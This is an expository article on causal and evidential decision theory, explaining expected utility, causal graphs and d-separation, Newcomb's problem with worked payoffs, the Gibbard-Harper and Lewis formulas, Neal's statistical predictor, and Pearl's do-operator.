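# Causal and evidential decision theory, and how causal graphs define what an agent can influence

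## Expected utility, causal graphs and the flow of information through them

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that can deliberate and act) should choose when the results are uncertain. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act scores well if it is evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause. The two rules agree about most ordinary choices but disagree in cases such as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

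Much of the recent work on this dispute uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables with arrows running from cause to effect. The method goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, among others, gave it its modern form. The graphs help here because an act and an outcome can be correlated for several reasons, and only some of them mean that the agent can influence the outcome.

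### Expected utility

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the working example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The decision is set out in a table. The rows are the available acts, and the columns are states of the world, which the walker cannot control, with their probabilities. Each cell contains an outcome and its utility, a number that measures how much the walker wants that outcome.

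| | It rains (0.6) | It does not rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

The probabilities are usually the walker's own degrees of belief, though the same calculation works with objective chances. Most contemporary decision theorists treat utility as a measure of preference, and those preferences can be entirely unselfish. Utility is different from money, and it need not be pleasure.

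The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If getting wet rates 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking dry and free 8, the walker ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So the numbers need a basis beyond the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. For example, a person might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero point and the unit are free choices, as they are for temperature.

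In general, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. The whole dispute is about that subscript. Under EDT, P_A(o) is the ordinary conditional probability P(o | A): the probability that A and o both hold, divided by the probability of A. Under CDT it has to be something that ignores whatever A merely indicates. For the umbrella the two readings agree, as long as carrying one is no guide to the weather. But suppose the walker tends to reach for it on mornings when she has half-heard a gloomy forecast. Then reaching for the umbrella is a sign of rain, although no umbrella ever caused a shower.

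### What a causal graph contains

The nodes of a causal graph are variables, things that can take one of several values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. In a slightly simplified version, the knob sets the gas level, the gas and the igniter together produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat:

knob → gas → flame → meat, with a further arrow igniter → flame

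A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, so the gas and the igniter are the parents of the flame. Its *descendants* are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. The flame and the meat are descendants of the igniter, but the gas is not. Following arrows forward must never lead back to the starting point, which is why the graph is called a directed acyclic graph.

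An arrow means that one variable directly influences another, where "directly" is relative to the variables included in the graph. If the graph left out the flame, the gas would become a direct cause of the cooking. When there is no arrow between two variables, such as the knob and the igniter, neither directly influences the other. A graph of this simple kind also assumes that no hidden cause influences both.

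To get probabilities out of the drawing, one gives each variable a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A variable with no parents contributes its unconditional probability. This factorisation is one way of writing the *causal Markov condition*: once you know the values of a variable's parents, only its descendants in the graph can give you further information about it. Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, and a third variable *screens them off* from each other if they become independent once you learn its value. A variable's parents together screen it off from everything else in the graph except its descendants.

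The condition is an assumption about well-chosen variables. It fails if the graph omits a common cause of two of its variables, or if the variables overlap in meaning. For example, a household's spending on food and rent will correlate with its spending on rent and fuel because both totals include rent, though neither total causes the other. Certain pairs of measurements in quantum physics also correlate without a local common cause that explains them. Defenders reply that ordinary science already relies on the condition. A randomised trial removes every shared cause of taking a drug and recovering. Researchers then infer from any remaining correlation that the drug works, which follows only if correlations need a causal explanation.

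### Open and blocked paths

Two variables can be informative about each other even if neither causes the other. Whether they are depends on the paths between them, which may follow arrows in either direction. Whether information passes through a variable on a path depends on how the path's arrows meet there.

In a *chain*, one variable influences another through an intermediary. The knob on the grill affects the meat through the flame. A cook who sees the knob on high will expect the meat to be well done, but if they can already see the flame, they learn nothing more about the meat from the knob.

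A *common cause* has arrows to two effects. For example, hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and burglaries, so a week of high ice-cream sales suggests more burglaries. Among weeks with the same temperature, this correlation disappears.

A *collider* has arrows coming in from both sides, and it behaves the opposite way. Learning about the common effect makes two independent causes informative about each other. Suppose the gas fails one time in ten and the igniter, independently, also fails one time in ten. At first, the cook learns nothing about the gas by finding that the igniter works. If the grill then doesn't light, the probability that the gas has failed rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53 percent. If the cook now finds that the igniter is working, the gas must have failed. If the igniter is dead, that explains why the grill didn't light, and the probability that the gas has failed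 too drops back to 10 percent. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013) makes the same point about unrelated causes of a symptom. Evidence from further downstream has the same effect. A steak that is still raw after twenty minutes is a sign that there was no flame, so it also links the gas and the igniter.

Learning a variable's value and revising the other probabilities to match is called *conditioning* on it. Let Z be the set of variables someone has conditioned on. Then Z blocks a path if either of the following is true:

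- some variable on the path that is not a collider is in Z;
- some variable on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A path is closed if Z blocks it at any point, and open otherwise. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z *d-separates* them, and they are independent given Z.

The theorem behind this rule dates from 1988 and is stated in *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013). Every independence the rule finds in a graph holds in every probability distribution that factorises along that graph. Any independence the rule misses fails in at least one such distribution, so nobody could infer it from the arrows alone. An open path therefore allows a correlation but does not guarantee one. For example, a cause might act on an effect by two routes that cancel exactly.

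The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z imply the same independences. In all three, X and Z may be correlated but are independent given Y. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on the correlations among the three variables can determine which graph is right. This doesn't matter for predicting Z from X, but it does for changing Z by changing X, which would work only in the first graph.

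### A barometer and a storm

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and makes a storm more likely. The needle has no effect on the weather. The graph is

needle ← pressure → storm

Suppose the pressure is low on 25 percent of days. The needle falls with probability 0.9 if the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. A storm follows with probability 0.6 if the pressure is low and 0.04 otherwise. The factorisation gives the probability of every combination. For example, the probability of low pressure, a falling needle and a storm is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.135.

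| Pressure | Needle | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | falls | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| Low | stays up | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Normal | falls | 0.003 | 0.072 |
| Normal | stays up | 0.027 | 0.648 |

Before anyone looks at the needle, the probability of a storm is the sum of the storm column, 0.18. The needle falls with probability 0.3, and the probability that it falls and a storm comes is 0.135 + 0.003 = 0.138. So the probability of a storm given a falling needle is 0.138 / 0.3 = 0.46, up from 0.18. If the needle stays up, the probability drops to 0.042 / 0.7 = 0.06.

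The needle's position changes the probability of a storm only because it is evidence about the pressure. Someone who already knows that the pressure is low should put the probability of a storm at 60 percent wherever the needle stands. Pressure is a common cause of the needle's position and the storm, so conditioning on it blocks the only path between them.

A fourth variable brings in a collider. Suppose the needle sometimes errs because one barometer in five is faulty. A sound barometer always tracks the pressure, while the needle of a faulty one falls half the time regardless. (This reproduces the 0.9 and 0.1 above.) The path from the fault to the storm is

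fault → needle ← pressure → storm

If the observer hasn't seen the needle, learning that the barometer is faulty leaves the probability of a storm at 18 percent, because the needle is a collider and blocks the path between the barometer's condition and the storm. Seeing the needle fall opens the path and raises the probability to 46 percent. If she then learns that the barometer is faulty, the probability returns to 18 percent, and if she learns that it is sound, the probability rises to 60 percent. Once she has seen the needle fall, the barometer's condition is therefore evidence about the storm, even though it has no influence on the weather.

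A *back-door path* is a path that begins with an arrow *into* its starting variable. The only path from the needle to the storm, needle ← pressure → storm, is a back-door path. Conditioning on the right variables can block such a path, as conditioning on pressure does here, but conditioning on a collider can open one. In decision problems, the path starts at the agent's act and ends at whatever the agent cares about. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) trace EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem to a back-door path.

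### The world's graph and the agent's

The 25 percent chance of low pressure could be a fact about a town's weather or a measure of how strongly a particular observer expects low pressure today. The arrows can likewise represent either the world or someone's beliefs about it. An epidemiologist's graph is normally a hypothesis about the world. In decision theory, the graph describes what the agent believes, correctly or not, because the question is what it makes sense to do given those beliefs. Someone who thinks barometers control the weather has a graph with an arrow from needle to storm, and her choices may be perfectly reasonable given that graph. Halpern and Piermont show that if a person's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, an outsider can infer from those preferences a causal model, a set of probabilities and a set of utilities.

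Reading the graph this way creates a difficulty for the Markov condition. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes two meteorologists, one of whom is right, but you don't know which. The first puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai both at 0.8, the second puts both at 0.4, and each regards the two events as independent. Your probability for bad air in Shanghai is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the first meteorologist is more likely to be right, and your probability for bad air should rise to about 0.67. Your beliefs therefore reasonably correlate two events that you take to be causally unconnected. Adding a node for which meteorologist is right could account for the correlation, but the graph would no longer be purely causal, because a meteorologist's being right does not cause the weather. The barometer example avoids the difficulty because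 it treats the chances as known.

Suppose the observer now pushes the needle down with her finger instead of just looking at it. Pearl would write this as do(needle = low). In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a dog forces the barometer reading up whatever the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has a tidier version, in which an experimenter sets the dial with a randomising device so that the setting does not depend on the pressure. Nobody would expect pushing the needle down to bring on a storm, even though the table above gives a 46 percent probability of a storm when the needle is low.

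## Newcomb's problem and the two rules it divides

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and first wrote about it in his dissertation.

A woman stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would two-box. She knows all of this, including that the predictor is usually right about people and can no longer change the contents.

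| | Forecast of one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast of two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent plays once, cares only about the money, and values every extra dollar equally. She has plenty of time to think after the predictor fills the box. The statistician Neal (2026) calls this later time crucial in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, because her earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast.

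Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

### The two arguments

The argument for taking one box goes like this:

1. If she takes only the opaque box, it very probably contains $1,000,000. If she takes both, it is very probably empty.
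2. The value of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities given that she performs the act.
3. She should perform the act with the higher value.
4. So she should take only the opaque box.

The argument for taking both is:

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and nothing she does now can change that.
2. If it is full, taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing.
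3. If one act turns out better than another in every possible state of the world, and the acts have no influence on which state is the actual one, she should choose the better act.
4. So she should take both.

Under the principle of *dominance*, she should choose an act that does better in every state. Nozick imagined a friend sitting on the far side of the boxes, who can see into the opaque one but may not speak. She knows that whatever the friend sees, the friend will hope she takes both.

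Two-boxers agree that the agent's choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains, and they expect it to be empty when they take both boxes. They reject evidential theory's measure of value because it credits an act with good outcomes that the act only indicates. One-boxers usually agree that the contents are fixed and that both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, but they reject the dominance principle as stated above. A few writers have instead defended one-boxing by arguing that the choice in some sense causes the earlier forecast, but Nozick set backwards causation aside and most of the literature has followed him.

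Causal and evidential theorists both have to restrict dominance reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. Both sides reject this argument, because studying influences whether he passes and is also evidence about whether he will. Causal theorists accept dominance reasoning as long as the acts don't influence the states, while evidential theorists also require that the acts be no evidence about the states. Newcomb's problem divides them because the choice is evidence about the prediction but doesn't influence it.

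Some people who hesitate at 99 percent accuracy think that one-boxing would clearly be right if the predictor were perfect, because the agent could then receive only $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. Causal theorists reply that a one-boxer who was certain of her million would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. They hold that certainty about the prediction doesn't change which choice is rational, because she still can't influence the prediction.

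### What each rule calculates

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time. EDT then gives:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. If its accuracy is R, both for people who take one box and for people who take two, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever R is above 0.5005, barely better than tossing a coin. If the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, the threshold would be 0.55.

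Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. At that accuracy, EDT still favors one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal suspects that many people would still take only one box.

For CDT, let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. Since her choice has no effect on the contents, she uses the same p for both acts:

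- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Causal decision theory values two-boxing at exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever probability p the agent gives to the million being in the opaque box. But p depends on what she expects herself to do. With the 99 percent predictor, if she is sure that she will take both boxes, p is 0.01, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000. If she is sure that she will take one, p is 0.99, and the values are $990,000 and $991,000. So a causal theorist can admit that a committed two-boxer has poor prospects while denying that leaving the $1,000 behind would improve them.

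### Three formulas from before the graphs

The EDT calculation is an instance of a formula that Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and U(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, one practical advantage is that the states need not be independent of the act. For example, the states could be "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither act dominates the other with these states, but the values are still $990,000 and $11,000, because the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act she chooses.

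A causal theory can't leave the choice of states this open. Suppose we try to make Jeffrey's formula causal by replacing P(S | A) with the plain probability P(S). If the states are "full" and "empty", two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If they are "right" and "wrong", one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead. The second pair causes trouble because her choice partly determines whether the forecast is right. Once the predictor has forecast one-boxing, she makes the forecast right or wrong by what she takes. A causal formula therefore needs either a special kind of probability or a special kind of state.

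Allan Gibbard and William Harper took the first route in 1978, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis six years earlier. They used the probabilities of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if she did something:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A & S)

Here A □→ S means "if she were to do A, S would hold". On Stalnaker's account, this is true if S holds in the possible world most like the actual one among those where she does A. Her act doesn't cause the forecast, so the probability that the box would be full if she took only that box, or if she took both, is the probability that it is full. The formula therefore reproduces the CDT calculation above. Gibbard and Harper called Jeffrey's quantity an act's *value*, meaning how welcome news of the act would be, and their own its *utility*, meaning how effectively the act would serve the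 agent's goals.

Ordinary counterfactuals don't always hold the past fixed, though. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep and who got up at eight. We would naturally say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. In the same way, someone might say, "If I were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it." On Gibbard and Harper's reading, this is false if she in fact takes one box and the predictor foresaw that, even if the predictor is infallible. The article accepts that they can stipulate this reading. But then the ordinary meaning of "if I were to" doesn't support two-boxing, and they need some other reason to think that counterfactuals of the stipulated kind should guide choices.

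Chance creates a more technical difficulty. Suppose she never tosses a certain coin. It may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, in which case the probabilities of the two counterfactuals don't add up to one. Brian Skyrms and Lewis avoided this by putting the causal information into the states. Lewis's states are *dependency hypotheses*. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. His formula is:

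U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A)

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem there are two. According to one, taking only the opaque box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. According to the other, the yields would be nothing and $1,000. These are just the columns of the payoff table. "The forecast is right" isn't a dependency hypothesis, because it doesn't specify what each act would yield. Where chance is involved, a hypothesis can specify the chances of the various results, and U(K & A) is then an average over those results.

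A causal theory gives the states the same weights whatever the agent does, and accounts for the agent's influence through the results each act would have in each state. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that he would pass only if he studied, 0.4 to passing either way, and 0.2 to failing either way. Passing is worth 10 to him, and studying subtracts 1. Then studying is worth (0.4 + 0.4) × 10 − 1 = 7 and not studying is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so he should study. The weights are the same in both calculations, but under the first hypothesis he passes if he studies and fails if he doesn't.

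Lewis thought it essential to use P(K) and not P(K | A). With P(K | A), the formula becomes Jeffrey's again, and one-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent's choice is evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, but she can't make one true by choosing, because each hypothesis already covers everything her choice could bring about. If the weights depended on the act, one-boxing would be credited with filling the box when it is only evidence that the box is full. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, reprinted from 1981), Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". An evidential theorist will deny that it is irrational, and Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues well disagreed with him about Newcomb problems. His explanation shows why he uses unconditional weights, but someone who thinks she should take one box has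 no independent reason to accept them.

### Could anyone face this choice?

Several philosophers have doubted that the problem deserves this much attention. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything the story seems to require. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, called it a science-fictional situation in 2014 and wrote that no real person has ever faced it or ever will. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez issued a challenge to those who think the problem forces a rethinking of EDT. He asked them to describe a genuine case in full and to explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it needs.

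A case doesn't have to be realistic to test a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that decision theory should cover all possible decision problems, and that many realistic problems have the same structure as Newcomb's. But if Mackie's complaint is correct, there is no coherent case to judge. It is also hard to know how far to trust intuitions about a predictor whose powers nobody can explain.

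Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge by looking for a predictor who is only fairly good and uses only ordinary statistics, since EDT and CDT already diverge at an accuracy of 50.05 percent. The predictor sorts people into categories and relies on different groups tending to behave differently. One category might be people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four attributes and their opposites make 16 categories. The attributes need not cause anyone's choice, as long as they correlate with it.

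The predictor also has to know what share of each category takes one box. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, so Neal's predictor deceives a large sample of people into believing they face the real problem, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants. People's choices might depend on how accurate they think the predictor is. If the data don't support the accuracy the sample was told, the predictor has to try again with a new sample and a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy people believe it has.

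Neal works through an example with two categories:

| | Share of population | Take one box |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80% | 5% |
| Category 2 | 20% | 55% |

If the predictor forecasts whatever most people in a category do, the forecast is right for 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor can forecast one-boxing for everyone in category 2 and for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of category 1. Its accuracy is then 77.0 percent for both groups. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000, so the theories conflict. In an example with three categories, the accuracy is 70.7 percent.

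EDT and CDT disagree only if the person choosing still regards her choice as evidence about the box after taking into account what she knows about herself. A predictor can be accurate across the population without meeting this condition. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger for failing it. In the story, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is one, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But her classmates have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box, so she can work out how the oracle will have treated someone like her. She has good reason to think the box is empty before she decides, and her decision gives her no further evidence. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take the extra $1,000.

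The conflict remains if she doesn't know her category, which is plausible when the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. It can also remain if she knows her category but has little idea how people in it choose. Neal calculates what she should believe in that situation about a predictor who is right 70 percent of the time. If there are two equally common categories and she has no other relevant information, she should believe there is exactly a 70 percent chance that the forecast about her was right. If the categories make up 80 and 20 percent of the population, the chance is 71.7 percent for someone in the larger category and 63.1 percent for someone in the smaller. This departs from the standard problem, but under EDT both should still take one box.

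The chooser's private knowledge is the biggest threat to the link between her choice and the forecast. She might think of an unusual argument for taking both boxes and doubt that a forecast based on her category could have accounted for it. Neal shows that private information need not break the link, but whether it would for real people is an empirical question.

There is a little evidence that people's choices are predictable in this way. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had used their answers to earlier questions to predict their choice in a small version of Newcomb's problem. The program did not exist, and only about a dollar was at stake. Sixty-five percent took one box. Looking back at the data, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have been right for 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers.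 They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones, but EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictions are only slightly better than chance.

Neal's scheme is a good answer to Mackie and Bermúdez, because Neal describes a mechanism and derives the probabilities from it. The scheme does not refute Ahmed's prediction. Neal agrees that nobody is likely to run the experiment, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

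### Neal's case for taking both boxes

Neal thinks that once we know how such a predictor works, we can see that taking both boxes is right. Neal makes an exception for predictors that simulate a person's thoughts. The argument starts with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Most people agree that avoiding cigarettes would be pointless in this case. Neal then moves to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem.

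In this version the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. If most people in the population would take one box, every participant's opaque box contains the million, and if most would take both, every opaque box is empty. Suppose a participant knows that the majority is 80 percent but not which choice it favours, and begins by thinking the two possibilities equally likely. If she sees herself as typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority. Given that she takes one box, the probability that most people do is

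(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet within any one population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't defend their choice by pointing to their greater wealth, as they often do in the standard problem. Each person takes their own choice as a sign of what most people do, so one-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor. An evidential theorist can still defend one-boxing in the impersonal version, but only by insisting that it is worth doing for the good news it gives about other people.

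For the standard problem, Neal draws on a story by John Pollock in which the predictor's accuracy comes from a gene. People with one variant tend to take one box, people with the other tend to take both, and the predictor fills the boxes accordingly. Suppose that after the boxes are filled, a player gets a rare chance to pay $500 for a test that reveals her variant. Once she has the result, she knows what the opaque box probably contains, and her choice is no longer evidence about it. According to both theories, she should then take both boxes, whichever variant she has. Neal asks why she shouldn't save the $500 and take both boxes without the test.

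A realistic predictor would rely on many causes at once. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, relatives and diet. A participant there doesn't know which of these differences connect her choice to the prediction, or how. Neal suspects that this ignorance tempts people to take one box, and that they would take both if they could see the actual causes, as they can with the lesion. If one-boxing is a mistake, this might explain why people make it, but it can't show that one-boxing is a mistake.

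Ahmed replies to the argument from the genetic test that, before the test, the agent's choice is a sign of what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't. She therefore faces two different decisions and can rationally choose differently in them. Her causal influence hasn't changed, but to assume that the change in evidence makes no difference is to assume from the outset that EDT is false.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Neal's argument needs the principle that if she would choose the same act whatever she learned, she should choose it without learning anything. The student who doesn't study could appeal to that principle too, since he would put his books away whether he learned for certain that he would pass or that he would fail. So the principle needs the same kind of restriction as dominance. A causal theorist will apply it to any fact that she can't influence, including her genes.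 An evidential theorist will apply it only to facts about which her choice gives no evidence, which excludes her genes before the test.

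## Which nodes an action can affect

The causal theorist's advice depends on which facts the agent can influence. In a causal graph, only the descendants of her act qualify. Pearl's *do-operator* turns this idea into a calculation, often known as graph surgery. To work out what would follow if she did a, or do(A = a) in symbols:

1. Find the node A that stands for her act.
2. Cut every arrow that enters A.
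3. Set A to a.
4. Recompute the probabilities of A's descendants, and leave every other variable alone.

Each variable contributes one factor to the probability of a complete state of affairs, and the surgery deletes the factor for A. MacDermott and colleagues give the definition in this form:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(A = a)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) over every variable except A

This applies to states of affairs in which A has the value a. All others get probability zero.

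When the observer pushes the barometer's needle down, her action deletes the needle's factor and leaves only the factors for the pressure and the storm. The probability of a storm is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.18, the same as before she touched the needle. If she had merely seen the needle fall, the probability would have been 0.46.

The surgery represents an act that affects the rest of the graph only through the node it sets. Many real acts also affect other nodes directly. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, imagine testing whether wealth makes a man happy by giving him a large sum of stolen money and telling him it is stolen. If he doesn't care where his money comes from, the gift is a clean intervention on his wealth. Most people would care, so the gift would also affect their happiness directly. We therefore need some causal knowledge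 to tell whether an act is a clean intervention.

### Both formulas on one graph

A causal decision theorist chooses the act a with the highest value of

E[U | do(A = a), observations]

and an evidential decision theorist chooses the one with the highest value of

E[U | A = a, observations]

Here E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar, and the observations are what the agent has already learned. Suppose for now that she has learned only about things her act can't affect.

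Newcomb's problem needs a graph in which every arrow is causal. The act doesn't cause the forecast and the forecast doesn't cause the act, so something else must explain why they match. A node for the agent's disposition to take one box or both can do this:

disposition → act → payoff

disposition → forecast → box → payoff

Suppose half of all people are disposed to take one box, everyone acts on their disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99 percent of the time. The table shows what happens to each node when the agent takes one box.

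| | Before any choice | A = one box (EDT) | do(A = one box) (CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Takes one box | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Forecast of one-boxing | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Opaque box full | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Expected payoff | $500,500 | $990,000 | $500,000 |

Conditioning on the act changes the probabilities at every node, because the act is evidence about the disposition, which affects the forecast, the box and the payoff. The surgery removes the arrow from the disposition to the act, so only the act and the payoff change. For two-boxing, conditioning gives a 1 percent chance of a full box and an expected payoff of $11,000, while the surgery leaves the chance at 50 percent and gives $501,000. An evidential theorist therefore takes one box, and a causal theorist takes both.

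The formulas also require different data. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an evidential theorist would only need to watch similar people choose and record what they receive. A causal theorist would need a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns people to one act or the other in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

### When the formulas agree

The formulas give the same values if the agent's observations block every back-door path from her act to her payoff. In the graph above there is one such path:

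act ← disposition → forecast → box → payoff

If the agent in Newcomb's problem could see that the opaque box was full, her observation would block the non-causal path between her choice and the box's contents. The causal and evidential formulas would then both give $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking two. In the umbrella example, there is no such path between carrying an umbrella and the rain, as long as the two have no common cause.

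Causal and evidential decision theory can give the same advice even when a back-door path is open. If Newcomb's predictor were right only 50.03 percent of the time, the path would still be open, but an evidential theorist would also take both boxes, because the accuracy would be below the 50.05 percent threshold for taking only one.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the two theories agree in simple settings, where events correlate with the agent's act if and only if the act causes them. Newcomb's problem breaks this condition because the box's contents correlate with an act that doesn't affect them. The condition can also fail because an act causes an event without correlating with it. In an example from Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016), smoking causes lung cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them from cancer, and the two effects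 cancel out exactly.

To put numbers on this, suppose half the population has the gene. Of those who do, 80 percent smoke, and of those who don't, 20 percent smoke. Their risks of cancer are:

| | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 16% | 10% |
| Lacks the gene | 26% | 20% |

The overall risk is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 26 = 18 percent among smokers and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 percent among non-smokers. Someone who doesn't know whether she has the gene learns nothing about her risk from her choice, so under EDT she should smoke if she enjoys it at all. After the graph surgery, the risk is 21 percent if she smokes and 15 percent if she doesn't, so under CDT she should smoke only if the pleasure is worth six extra percentage points of risk.

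This case is awkward for evidential decision theory because smoking raises her risk by six percentage points whether or not she has the gene, and she knows this. The evidential theorist can only reply that, because she doesn't know whether she has the gene, smoking is no worse news than abstaining.

### Responsiveness to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter start their definition of influence from the statistician Leonard Savage's model of a decision, rather than from a graph. In that model, an act and a state of the world together determine everything that happens. A variable is *responsive* to a decision if, in at least one state the agent thinks possible, different choices would give it different values. Otherwise, it is *unresponsive*.

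A smoker deciding whether to quit is in one of four states: she would get cancer only if she kept smoking, only if she quit, in both cases, or in neither. If she thinks either of the first two is possible, cancer is responsive to her decision. She can never fully observe which state she is in, because she can't both quit and keep smoking.

A variable can be responsive to a decision without being correlated with it. Suppose a gambler bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know her bet. She is equally likely to win whether she bets on heads or tails, so her bet is no evidence about whether she wins. But winning is responsive to her bet, because on any given toss one bet would win and the other would lose.

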